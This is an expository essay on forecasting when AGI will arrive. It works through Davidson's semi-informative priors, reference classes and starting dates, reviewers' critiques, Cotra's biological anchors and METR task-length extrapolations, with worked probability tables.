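Anyone who forecasts AGI from past failures to build it has to decide when those failures began. The starting date greatly affects the forecast under the time-invariant rule but has very little effect under Davidson's prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Forecasts using Davidson's prior depend mostly on the first-trial probability, which in turn depends on which past cases the forecaster thinks AGI resembles.

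The table gives the chance that AGI arrives in the ten years after 2026, assuming it hasn't arrived by then.

| Starting date | Years of failure by the end of 2026 | Time-invariant rule | First-trial probability 1/50 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 83 | 11% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12.5% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 26 | 28% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | 14 | 42% | 13.7% | 3.1% |

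The last column barely changes because the 1/300 prior already counts as 299 years of failure. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 removes 56 years of failure, which is most of the record under the time-invariant rule but only 56 years out of 369 with the 1/300 prior.

### Reasons for each starting date

Davidson defines the starting date as a time before which failures provide very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. People can reasonably disagree about when that was.

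In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of neurons, arguably the first technical work on artificial minds. There was no digital computer to run such a network on, so Davidson instead considers starting in 1945, the year he gives for the first digital computer. With the 1/300 prior, a 1945 start gives a 4.1% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, compared with 4.2% for a 1956 start.

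The case for starting in 1956 is that a field of researchers began trying to build AGI that year. Because this reason doesn't depend on how the research turned out, 1956 is the safest of the four dates.

Davidson considers a 2000 start because that is roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, his colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate of what it takes to match the brain. If AGI needs that much computing power, the attempts of the 1960s had no chance and their failure is uninformative. A forecaster could have chosen this threshold long before anyone reached it. But the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and nobody in 2000 was spending close to $1 billion on an AI system. Davidson's central estimate put 85% of the weight on 1956 and 15% on a late start, while his high-end estimate put 80% on a late start.

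The argument for starting in 2012 is that a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest that year by a wide margin, and much of the field then switched to deep learning. Decades of failure with other methods may be weak evidence about whether deep learning will succeed.

People choose 2012 as the starting date because deep learning worked, so a forecaster who starts there and also updates on that success counts it twice. Under the time-invariant rule, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises the odds of AGI within ten years from 1:7 to 5:7, as would evidence with a Bayes factor of 5. If the forecaster then updates on the success of deep learning, also with a Bayes factor of 5, the chance rises from 42% to 78%. Starting in 1956 and updating once would have given 42%.

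A forecaster could have made a similar mistake in 1985, when companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. If the forecaster had restarted the count in 1980 because of these systems, they would have given AGI a 67% chance of arriving by 1995. Anyone who restarts the count with every promising method will always be working from a short record of failure.

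The starting date could also be much earlier. Davidson mentions 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. He also considers 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would automate all of it. Starting in 5000 BC gives about a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, whether the first-trial probability is 1/50 or 1/1000.

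Davidson thinks that figure is misleading, because a year in the ancient world brought far less technological progress than a year does now. He therefore weights each year so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 is then worth 168 modern years if weighted by population, 220 if weighted by growth in the world economy, and 139 if weighted by growth in French income per person, a rough measure of technological progress. Applied to the ten years after 2026, these figures give a 3.3–4.6% chance under the time-invariant rule and 1.7–1.9% with the 1/300 prior. Including the years from 5000 BC to 1956 therefore lowers the forecast less than changing the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/1000, which would bring it down to 0.9%.

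### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson sets the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes. He chose them because he could get a meaningful number from each, and he doesn't claim they are the most relevant.

Davidson puts most trust in the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of the list, its first-trial probability would be 1/76. But the list leaves out goals that fields pursued and never reached. Davidson tries to correct for this with a conservative estimate of 1/300, which implies a 20% chance of AGI within 75 years of the start and 25% within a century.

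One could get 20% from the list by supposing that the listed successes make up 40% of all comparable goals and that the rest take far longer. If they make up 20%, the first-trial probability drops to about 1/680, and if they make up 60%, it rises to about 1/180. Davidson leaves the counting of failed goals to future research, so the size of this correction is a guess. His optimistic estimate for the class is 1/50, which gives even odds within 50 years. His lower limit is 1/3000, which gives a 3% chance within a century.

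The second class, technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, is a check on overconfidence. Suppose ten transformative technologies were in development, and each had failed for as long as AI had. A first-trial probability of 1/100 would give each one a 5.8% chance of arriving in the next ten years, so we should expect about 0.6 of them to arrive, or about 0.3 with 1/300. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, and perhaps fewer than 0.25, so he gets upper limits of 1/100 and 1/300 on the first-trial probability. He has very little confidence in the exact numbers.

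The same check works for individual technologies. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum summary *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests applying the prior to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Someone who finds 1/300 reasonable for AGI but far too high for mind reading should be able to explain the difference.

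Davidson's third class contains technological developments that transformed work and society. He assumes that there have been two, usually taken to be farming and the industrial revolution. He also assumes that the chance of such a development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives a modern rate of 1 in 130 per year. Spreading the two events evenly over 10,000 years would give 1 in 5,000. The 1 in 130 rate is an upper limit for AGI, since a transformative development could be something else. The class has at most two members, and possibly neither had an impact comparable to AGI's.

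The fourth class is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. If that rate stayed constant, mathematicians would solve half of them in about 117 years. This class has the best data of the four, because AI Impacts didn't pick the conjectures for their difficulty. Davidson still considers it the least informative class, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

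The table shows what each rate implies for the ten years after 2026, with a start in 1956.

| Basis for the first-trial probability | Rate | Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of scientific fields, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Technologies in development, looser upper limit | 1/100 | 5.6% |
| Transformative developments, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
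| Goals of scientific fields, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Goals of scientific fields, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.3% |

Davidson combined the classes informally. He favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, preferring the higher end, and said it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. For the ten years after 2026, his favoured range gives chances from 0.9% to 5.6%. None of the four classes yields an estimate of 1/1000. The bottom of the range rests on a judgement that AGI may be harder than the goals fields have reached before, rather than on a base rate.

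### The reference class problem

AGI belongs to all four classes, and each has its own rate. This is an example of the reference class problem. Any event falls into many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which one we use. Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report with Jeremy Strasser, has argued that the problem affects not only accounts that define probability as a frequency, as many philosophers thought, but most others too. A Bayesian who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide those beliefs.

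Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. There is a probability of success given that something is a mathematical conjecture, and another given that it is the central aim of a scientific field, and the two don't conflict. This clarifies what each number means, but a forecaster still has to choose one for AGI.

The common rule of using the narrowest class that has enough data doesn't help much here, because the narrowest class containing AGI has one member and no successes. Every wider class leaves out something that might matter. Davidson's reviewers suggested alternatives including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. An optimist can then cite the moon while a pessimist cites immortality, an exchange forecasters call "reference class tennis". Their original disagreement continues as a disagreement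 about which part of the historical record to use.

Reference classes are also too coarse to distinguish between similar events. Davidson admits that his judgements might not change if the definition of AGI were slightly harder or easier to meet. A large change would affect them, since "transformative development" would be the wrong class for a program that plays chess like a grandmaster. But someone who uses these classes will probably give the same first-trial probability to AI that matches any human at any cognitive task and to AI that matches most humans at most of them, although the second could come years earlier.

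Some reference classes are better than others. Davidson argues that the method wouldn't give the philosopher's stone the same chance as AGI just because both are ambitious goals, since its inputs would reflect the relevant differences between them. Alchemists started much earlier, no serious scientific field is looking for the stone now, and the stone is much more likely to be impossible, whereas human brains show that general intelligence can exist. We can use facts like these to rule out a bad comparison, but not to choose between 1/100 and 1/1000.

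### What the reviewers objected to

Hájek and Strasser connected reference classes to the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast the forecaster learns from failure. The forecaster can be confident of the first-trial probability and should use many virtual successes if AGI clearly belongs to one class whose members are about equally hard, but should use few if it belongs loosely to several classes that differ widely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 3.6% with half a virtual success, 4.2% with one and 5.1% with ten. Doubt about the reference class therefore lowers the forecast slightly, because the forecaster learns more from past failures.

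The computer scientist Joseph Halpern thought Davidson's report was the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people would think of many relevant factors that Davidson had missed. A government might turn against AI research, for example, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. He also thought a forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each major breakthrough, which the main model doesn't do. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out unknown factors and should count as one perspective among several.

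Halpern mainly objected to using a single probability at all. He would keep a set of distributions, each with a weight, and choose between actions by their regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available. Averaging the distributions into one number hides how unsure the forecaster is.

Davidson answered with an example in which this matters. Investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted distributions, four imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. On average, investing is worth 0.6, so someone who maximizes expected value doesn't invest. But not investing leads to a regret of 2 if AGI is near, while the regret from investing is at most 1, so someone who minimizes the worst regret invests.

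Under Halpern's weighted rule, the decision would reverse if the fifth distribution had less than half the weight of each of the others. Even this more cautious method needs weights, which come from the same disputed judgements about which comparisons are relevant. Davidson used a single probability because he wanted to start with the simplest version. To compare decision rules, he would have had to specify the possible actions and the value of each outcome.

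Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about presentation. Hanson writes that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while in others readers have to dig for them. Davidson's published summary names the four inputs, but most of the reasoning behind the first-trial probability, the input readers most need to check, is in separate supplements.

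A commenter on Epoch AI's summary of the report was more critical, saying that it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" and calling the approach useless. The reply was Davidson's argument that the trials matter little, because the first-trial probability and its reference classes largely determine the forecast. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the forecast still depends on comparisons that Davidson himself calls fairly weak.

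People have since disagreed about whether the reviews were damning. Halpern objected mostly to the report's precision and its use of one probability measure. He also said that if the goal was a single estimate, Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other.

### Who has the burden of proof?

Many people first react to a forecast of transformative AI this century by thinking it is too wild to accept without very strong evidence. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* tries to turn this reaction into specific priors. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had published Davidson's report. In 2021 he forecast AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, with a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The priors he considers don't depend on these figures.

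Karnofsky claimed a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. One prior for that claim comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

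Karnofsky replies that this century is easy to distinguish from a random one. If civilization lasts for billions of years, we live very near its beginning, when the most consequential events might well happen. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history. He thinks it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilization to begin in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. He accepts that other evidence would still have to raise that probability a great deal.

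One way to express the size of a burden of proof is the Bayes factor needed to get from the prior to the claim.

| Prior | Starting probability | Karnofsky's claim | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century, 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 15–30% | 18,000 to 43,000 |
| Most important century, 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 15–30% | 180 to 430 |
| Davidson, AGI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Davidson, AGI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
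| Davidson, AGI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The burden is enormous in the first row and almost nothing in the third, but the rows concern different events. For this to be the most important century in Karnofsky's sense, transformative AI has to arrive, it has to end the period in which humans are the main force in the world, and whatever replaces them has to be able to build a lasting galactic civilization. He gave the second and third steps at least a 50% chance each, given the step before. Someone who finds the conclusion incredible can therefore reject either of those steps and still expect transformative AI by 2060.

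Economic growth suggests another prior. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, while the AI Karnofsky describes could raise that rate to 100% or more. Recent growth figures showed no sign of such a change beginning, which he says makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

His main reply is that growth has been steady only over the past two centuries. Over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated, and one Open Philanthropy model that extends this acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. A second report for the same organization, which defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. This dispute is also about the starting date, because a sudden change looks unprecedented in a series that begins in 1800 but looks like a continuation of earlier acceleration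 in one that begins 10,000 years ago. The past two centuries resemble the present more closely, but they are a small sample of the ways economies can change.

Other sceptics point out that enthusiasts have often said, wrongly, that AI was about to match humans. Karnofsky cites a review of old forecasts which found that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. This history therefore looks more like one episode of overconfidence than a long series of independent failures.

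Even a long series of failed predictions would be weaker evidence against AGI than it seems. If enthusiasts always predict AGI within twenty years, whatever the state of the technology, their latest prediction is equally likely whether AGI is near or far. Its Bayes factor is 1, so it should leave the prior unchanged. Past hype is a good reason to ignore enthusiasts, but not to lower the probability of AGI below the prior.

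Karnofsky argues that none of these priors justifies dismissing a well-researched forecast. He makes a good case against the hype argument, but his case against the argument from growth is weaker because it relies on extending a curve through two centuries that don't fit it. The reports behind three of his four main angles came from his own organization, as he discloses, so they are not independent checks on its views.

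### When a trend is already running

A later dispute is over who has the burden of proof once there is a trend to extrapolate. People who expect AGI soon often point to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They argue that the burden falls mostly on anyone who expects this trend to break, as it did in 1995 on anyone who doubted that computer chips would keep improving. Sceptics reply that people could estimate the limit of chip improvement from the size of atoms, and that a trend in test results may not lead to whatever AGI requires.

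The sceptics also ask how people who once spread their probability over many decades came to concentrate it on the next few years. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance that AGI was more than 15 years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it will arrive within ten. The odds of AGI arriving by the same calendar date have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so the evidence from those five years must have favoured early arrival by at least 4:1. Someone who went from 2% to 50% for the same date would need evidence favouring early arrival by 49:1.

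A factor of 4 isn't hard to defend, because AI systems now do advanced mathematics and write complex programs, which many people expected to require general intelligence. A factor of 49 is much harder to defend, because it requires such systems to be very unlikely if AGI is still decades away. The sceptics think they are fairly likely in that case. They argue that solid performance on technical tasks has turned out to need surprisingly little general intelligence, and they note that AI systems still learn from far more examples than people do.

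Sceptics and believers both have a prior, so neither can place the whole burden of proof on the other. The time-invariant rule can be applied to the trend as well as to AGI. A trend that has held for seven years has a $7/11$, or 64%, chance of holding for another four. If it would by then have reached a level at which AGI has even odds of existing, AGI has a 32% chance of arriving by that route. A sceptic who expects the trend to break has to argue against the 64%, and a believer who expects it to end in AGI has to argue for more than even odds at the end.

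### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can give each one a weight, as Davidson did with his three definitions of a trial. These weights form a hyperprior, which is a distribution over priors, and the forecaster should update them to reflect that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.

Davidson explains why with the example of a button. A single coin toss has set the chance that each press makes a pop at either 80% or 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the 80% setting becomes much less likely, and the chance of a pop on the second press falls to 14%. Someone who still gave the two settings equal weight would put that chance at 40.5%.

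Fixed weights also lead to contradictions. Suppose the two settings are 50% and zero. Someone who thinks the settings equally likely must think there is at least a 50% chance that the button stays silent for ever. But if they never update the weights, they give each press a 25% chance of a pop, so the chance of three silent presses is $0.75^3$, or 42%. They would then think three silent presses less likely than endless silence, which is impossible because endless silence includes those three presses.

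The next table applies this to five of the rates from Davidson's reference classes. It treats his limits as if they were estimates and starts with equal weights in 1956.

| First-trial probability | Initial weight | Probability of 70 failures | Weight at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 20% | 41% | 12% |
| 1/130 | 20% | 65% | 18% |
| 1/170 | 20% | 71% | 20% |
| 1/300 | 20% | 81% | 23% |
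| 1/3000 | 20% | 98% | 27% |

The chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 3.3%, compared with 3.9% if the weights had stayed equal. The update is small because 70 years of failure are only 2.4 times as likely under the lowest rate as under the highest. The record is enough to reject a very bad prior. If Laplace's rule were added to the set as a sixth member, with the same initial weight as the others, it would end up with 0.4% of the total weight. But the record does little to distinguish between 1/50 and 1/3000, so the final weights mostly reflect the forecaster's initial opinion of the classes.

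Davidson also uses the weight on "AGI is impossible" as a check on high first-trial probabilities. If impossibility starts with a weight of 20% and the rest goes to a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures up to 2020 raise the weight on impossibility to 29%. With 1/10, they raise it to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 6.3% with 1/100. Davidson finds such large updates implausible, which is one of his reasons for preferring values below 1/100.

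Weights on starting dates need more care. Suppose a forecaster uses a first-trial probability of 1/50 and gives equal weight to starts in 1956 and 2012. If the right start is 2012, AGI had no chance before then, so 56 of the 70 years of failure were certain. The failures therefore favour the 2012 start, and updating on them raises its weight to 65% by the end of 2026. This shift in weight raises the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 10.7% to 11.6%.

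That would be correct if the forecaster had given 2012 a weight of 50% in 1956. Nobody then had a reason to single out 2012, and someone who spread their weight evenly over starting dates in the next hundred years would have given it 1%. A forecaster who gives it 50% today is relying on what deep learning has achieved since 2012, and shouldn't use those achievements again as evidence that AGI is near.

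## Counting effort instead of years

A count of yearly failures gives 1957 and 2020 equal weight, although a dollar bought about 100 billion times as much computation in 2020 as when the field began. A forecaster can instead put the prior on the amount of effort that transformative AI requires, then convert it into a prior over dates by forecasting how fast people will add researchers and computers.

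### Research effort

Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have spent on AI. Percentages suit a forecaster who can't say whether AGI will take a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million. They also follow from a common economic model of research,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\phi},$$

in which $A$ is the level of the technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, $\delta$ is a constant, and $\phi$ captures whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. If $\phi$ is below 1, $A$ grows roughly in proportion to $R^{1/(1-\phi)}$, where $R$ is the total of researcher-years so far. Every 1% increase in $R$ then raises $A$ by the same percentage, and Davidson assumes that each such rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

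If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more of them. Davidson took 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014, as the ordinary pace behind his 1/300. For AI he used 11%, from the growth in peer-reviewed papers. At those rates, a year of AI research contains as many trials as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40, so the semi-informative formula gives

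$$\frac{40}{299+159+40} = 8\%,$$

twice the 4% from calendar years.

Growth in effort has a limited effect here because it gives past failures more weight too. However fast the field grows, the chance can't exceed $16/80$, the same 20% that Laplace's rule gave. The growth rate is also uncertain. Davidson's sources implied rates from 3% to 21% a year, which give a 3% to 11% chance by 2036.

### Computing power

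For his third definition, Davidson counted 1% increases in the computing power, or compute, used in the largest training run so far. To convert between research effort and compute, he used a study of image recognition. Over seven years, researchers had cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research effort as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

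The 299 years of extra failure in his prior contain 18 doublings of research effort at the ordinary pace. These are worth 91 doublings of compute, or 27.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson started the count at the compute that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the largest run was GPT-3, at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and $4.6 million, which was 17.7 orders of magnitude higher. For 2036 he assumed that a dollar would buy 100 times as much compute as in 2020, and that the most expensive run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Those assumptions add 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude:

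$$\frac{3.3}{27.3+17.7+3.3} = 7\%, \qquad \frac{6.3}{27.3+17.7+6.3} = 12\%.$$

The average is about 10%. Davidson's central estimate for compute trials was higher, at 15%, because he averaged this method with three others based on the compute of brains and of evolution. Two of those start counting failures only once training runs reached $10^{21}$ FLOP, so most of the increase from 10% to 15% comes from a later starting date.

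The starting date matters more when trials measure effort than when they measure calendar years. Effort has grown so much since 1956 that the failures are more surprising, so a forecaster learns more from them. Davidson's high estimate for researcher-year trials was 15%. Starting in 2000 raises it to 25%, while using half a virtual success lowers it to 9%.

Davidson's lower assumption about compute now looks far too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites Epoch AI data that put growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute gains 3.3 orders of magnitude in six years, so in 2026 it would reach the lower level that Davidson assumed for 2036. It would reach his higher level in early 2032. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes estimates of $2 \times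 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4 and more than $10^{26}$ for GPT-4.5, which fit this pace. These estimates come from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's work, so they are only a rough check.

The next table updates Davidson's calculation, assuming that compute grew 3.6-fold a year until the end of 2026 and that AGI had not arrived by then. It measures research effort in ordinary years and compute in orders of magnitude.

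| Measure of effort | Extra failures in the prior | Failures by the end of 2026 | Effort added in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 299 | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Research effort | 299 | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Compute, if spending stops growing | 27.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 | 2.5% |
| Compute, if the top run costs $100 billion by 2036 | 27.3 | 21.0 | 3.0 | 5.8% |
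| Compute, if growth stays at 3.6-fold a year | 27.3 | 21.0 | 5.6 | 10.3% |

The last row is hard to believe because, with Davidson's assumption about prices, it implies a training run in 2036 that costs about $37 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Either the price of computation falls much faster than he assumed, or growth in training computation slows before 2036.

### From a required amount to a date

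The same conversion works for any prior over the effort required. Write $x$ for the logarithm (base 10) of the required effort, $G(x)$ for its cumulative probability and $g(x)$ for its density. If $x(t)$ is the logarithm of the effort available at time $t$, transformative AI has arrived by then whenever the requirement is no higher than $x(t)$. So

$$F(t) = G(x(t)), \qquad f(t) = g(x(t))\,x'(t), \qquad h(t) = \frac{g(x(t))\,x'(t)}{1-G(x(t))}.$$

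The growth rate $x'(t)$ multiplies both the density and the hazard rate.

Suppose the prior over the compute needed for transformative AI is log-flat across the ten orders of magnitude above today's level. If compute grows fivefold a year, it gains 0.70 orders of magnitude annually and crosses the whole range in about 14 years, each with a 7% chance of arrival as seen from today. If compute grows only by a factor of 1.5 a year, the crossing takes 57 years, each with a 1.8% chance. A log-flat prior over effort therefore becomes a flat prior over dates while growth is steady. A prior flat over the raw number of operations would instead put 90% of the probability in the last factor of ten, which compute growing fivefold a year crosses in 17 months.

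Now suppose that growth is fivefold a year for five years and then slows to 1.5 times a year because investors lose patience. The chance of arrival in the first five years is 35%. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the slowdown cuts the hazard rate from 11% to 3% a year. The median wait, measured from today, lengthens from 7 years to 13.5, although the prior over the requirement is unchanged.

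Errors in the requirement and in the growth rate also affect the forecast date differently. At fivefold annual growth, overestimating the requirement by a factor of ten delays the date by 1.4 years, however far away it is. Halving the growth rate on the logarithmic scale doubles the entire wait.

Davidson also considered a log-flat prior, which ran from $10^{21}$ FLOP, the compute for running a brain-sized system for two weeks, to $10^{41}$, his figure for the compute of evolution. He set aside 20% for higher requirements and spread the rest evenly, so each order of magnitude had a 4% chance. This prior gave a 15% or 29% chance of arrival by 2036, depending on spending. Each tenfold increase that fails raises the chance that the next one succeeds, because less of the range remains, whereas under the beta prior each failure lowers that chance.

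By the end of 2026, compute would have crossed 5.8 of the 20 orders of magnitude, which uses up 23% of the probability. If the next ten years add three more, the log-flat prior gives a 16% chance of AGI in that time, compared with 5.8% in the table. Someone who chooses the higher number must be fairly confident that repeating evolution's computation would be enough.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast that works this way is Ajeya Cotra's, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, which Eliezer and Humbali argue about in Yudkowsky's dialogue. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress, so it estimates when transformative AI will arrive by estimating when someone will be able to afford enough compute to train it.

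Cotra compared the requirement with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The smallest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. Others were the computation needed to train a brain-sized network on tasks with a horizon of seconds, weeks or years. The largest was all the computation animal nervous systems performed during evolution. She spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. She then forecast the price of computation, the willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Her median arrival date was 2052.

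Even the anchors are hard to establish. Davidson gives Cotra's figure for evolution as $10^{41}$ FLOP, while Alexander gives $10^{45}$. At fivefold annual growth, it would take almost six years to cover that difference.

Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, thinks Cotra was right about much, including the central role of compute and the rise in spending. Her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied mostly on the same image-recognition study as Davidson, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, partly because researchers couldn't yet optimize for it directly. The later data suggest that efficiency triples every year. Alexander thinks the rates differ because researchers had already found the easy improvements for such an old task, while many more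 remained at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

Effective compute combines the amount of compute with how efficiently people use it. Cotra's inputs implied growth of 3.6 times a year, but the actual rate was 10.7. Alexander describes the required growth as twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant 3.6 times a year, that would take 22 years from 2020, and at 10.7 times it would take 12. Cotra's own projection was more complicated, but this shows how one wrong growth rate can make a forecast a decade too late.

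In 2023 Davidson published a revised model in which AI speeds up its own development. The model's median forecast was 2043. John Crox later reran it with growth rates measured by Epoch AI and got 2030. That date matches many current forecasts, which Alexander finds impressive. But the measurements test only the model's growth rates. Nobody has tested its estimate of how much compute AGI requires, because AGI hasn't arrived.

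This is the main complaint in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, which argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, or if one of them is probably right, but not if the method for choosing them is no longer tied to the question. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the evolution anchor, and according to the reply, their nervous systems obviously have no bearing on how humans became intelligent.

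Alexander defends Cotra's forecast by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of gifts from aliens. The two might cancel, but nobody would then trust the middle of the forecast. The cancellation does show that Cotra's median doesn't depend on the extreme anchors, but not that the middle anchor is right. It also doesn't justify the tails of the forecast, where nothing offsets the extreme anchors.

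The two also disagree about whether compute is still the right thing to count. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models use more compute when they answer, called test-time compute. The reply estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A count of training compute leaves out this kind of progress, and so do Davidson's trials. A commenter objected that the gain is limited, because test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people. Alexander thinks the gain was too small to explain much of Cotra's error.

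Cotra's results were also too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, noted that the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the rate at which compute gets cheaper, when both should have been distributions. A forecaster in 2020 who was certain of the twelve orders of magnitude but thought 3.6 and 10.7 equally likely would still have split their probability between the early 2030s and the early 2040s.

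### Task length

Hardly anyone has an intuition about whether AGI needs $10^{28}$ or $10^{34}$ operations, but most people can picture a month's work. METR measures AI systems in terms of human working time. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates these horizons. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and typically about four people try each one. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate of the time.

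If the current horizon is $H_0$, the required horizon is $H^*$ and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

METR's last clear measurement, for Claude Mythos in May 2026, was at least 16 hours. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the recent doubling time was 4 to 4.5 months. METR originally estimated about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table shows how long the trend would take to get from 16 hours to each of four possible requirements.

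| Required horizon | Doublings | Wait, doubling every 4 months | Wait, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| One work-month (160 hours) | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 3.4 years | 6.0 years |

If the horizon grows at the faster rate from May 2026, it reaches one work-month in June 2027 and ten work-years in October 2029. The extrapolation doesn't show which of these horizons is required. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously accelerate its own improvement. He thinks a requirement of years is unlikely, since people can split most long projects into shorter tasks, and employees who stay for less than a year still do useful work.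 He also warns that a one-month horizon in real work could correspond to a very different number on METR's scale.

A forecaster who puts a log-flat prior on the requirement, between one work-month and ten work-years, gets arrival dates spread evenly over only 2.3 years. The range is narrow because the horizon grows quickly and the prior rules out requirements above ten work-years. If the forecaster also gives a 30% chance that success at such tasks, however long, is not enough for transformative AI, the 90th percentile depends on their forecast for that case and could be decades away.

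METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An error in the starting point only shifts the dates by a fixed amount. If the true horizon was 64 hours in May 2026, the dates in the table come 8 months earlier if the doubling time is four months, and 14 months earlier if it is seven. The greater problem is that METR can no longer tell whether the doubling time has changed, and a forecaster needs the doubling time for every remaining doubling.

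Some doublings of task length may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems, without requiring difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

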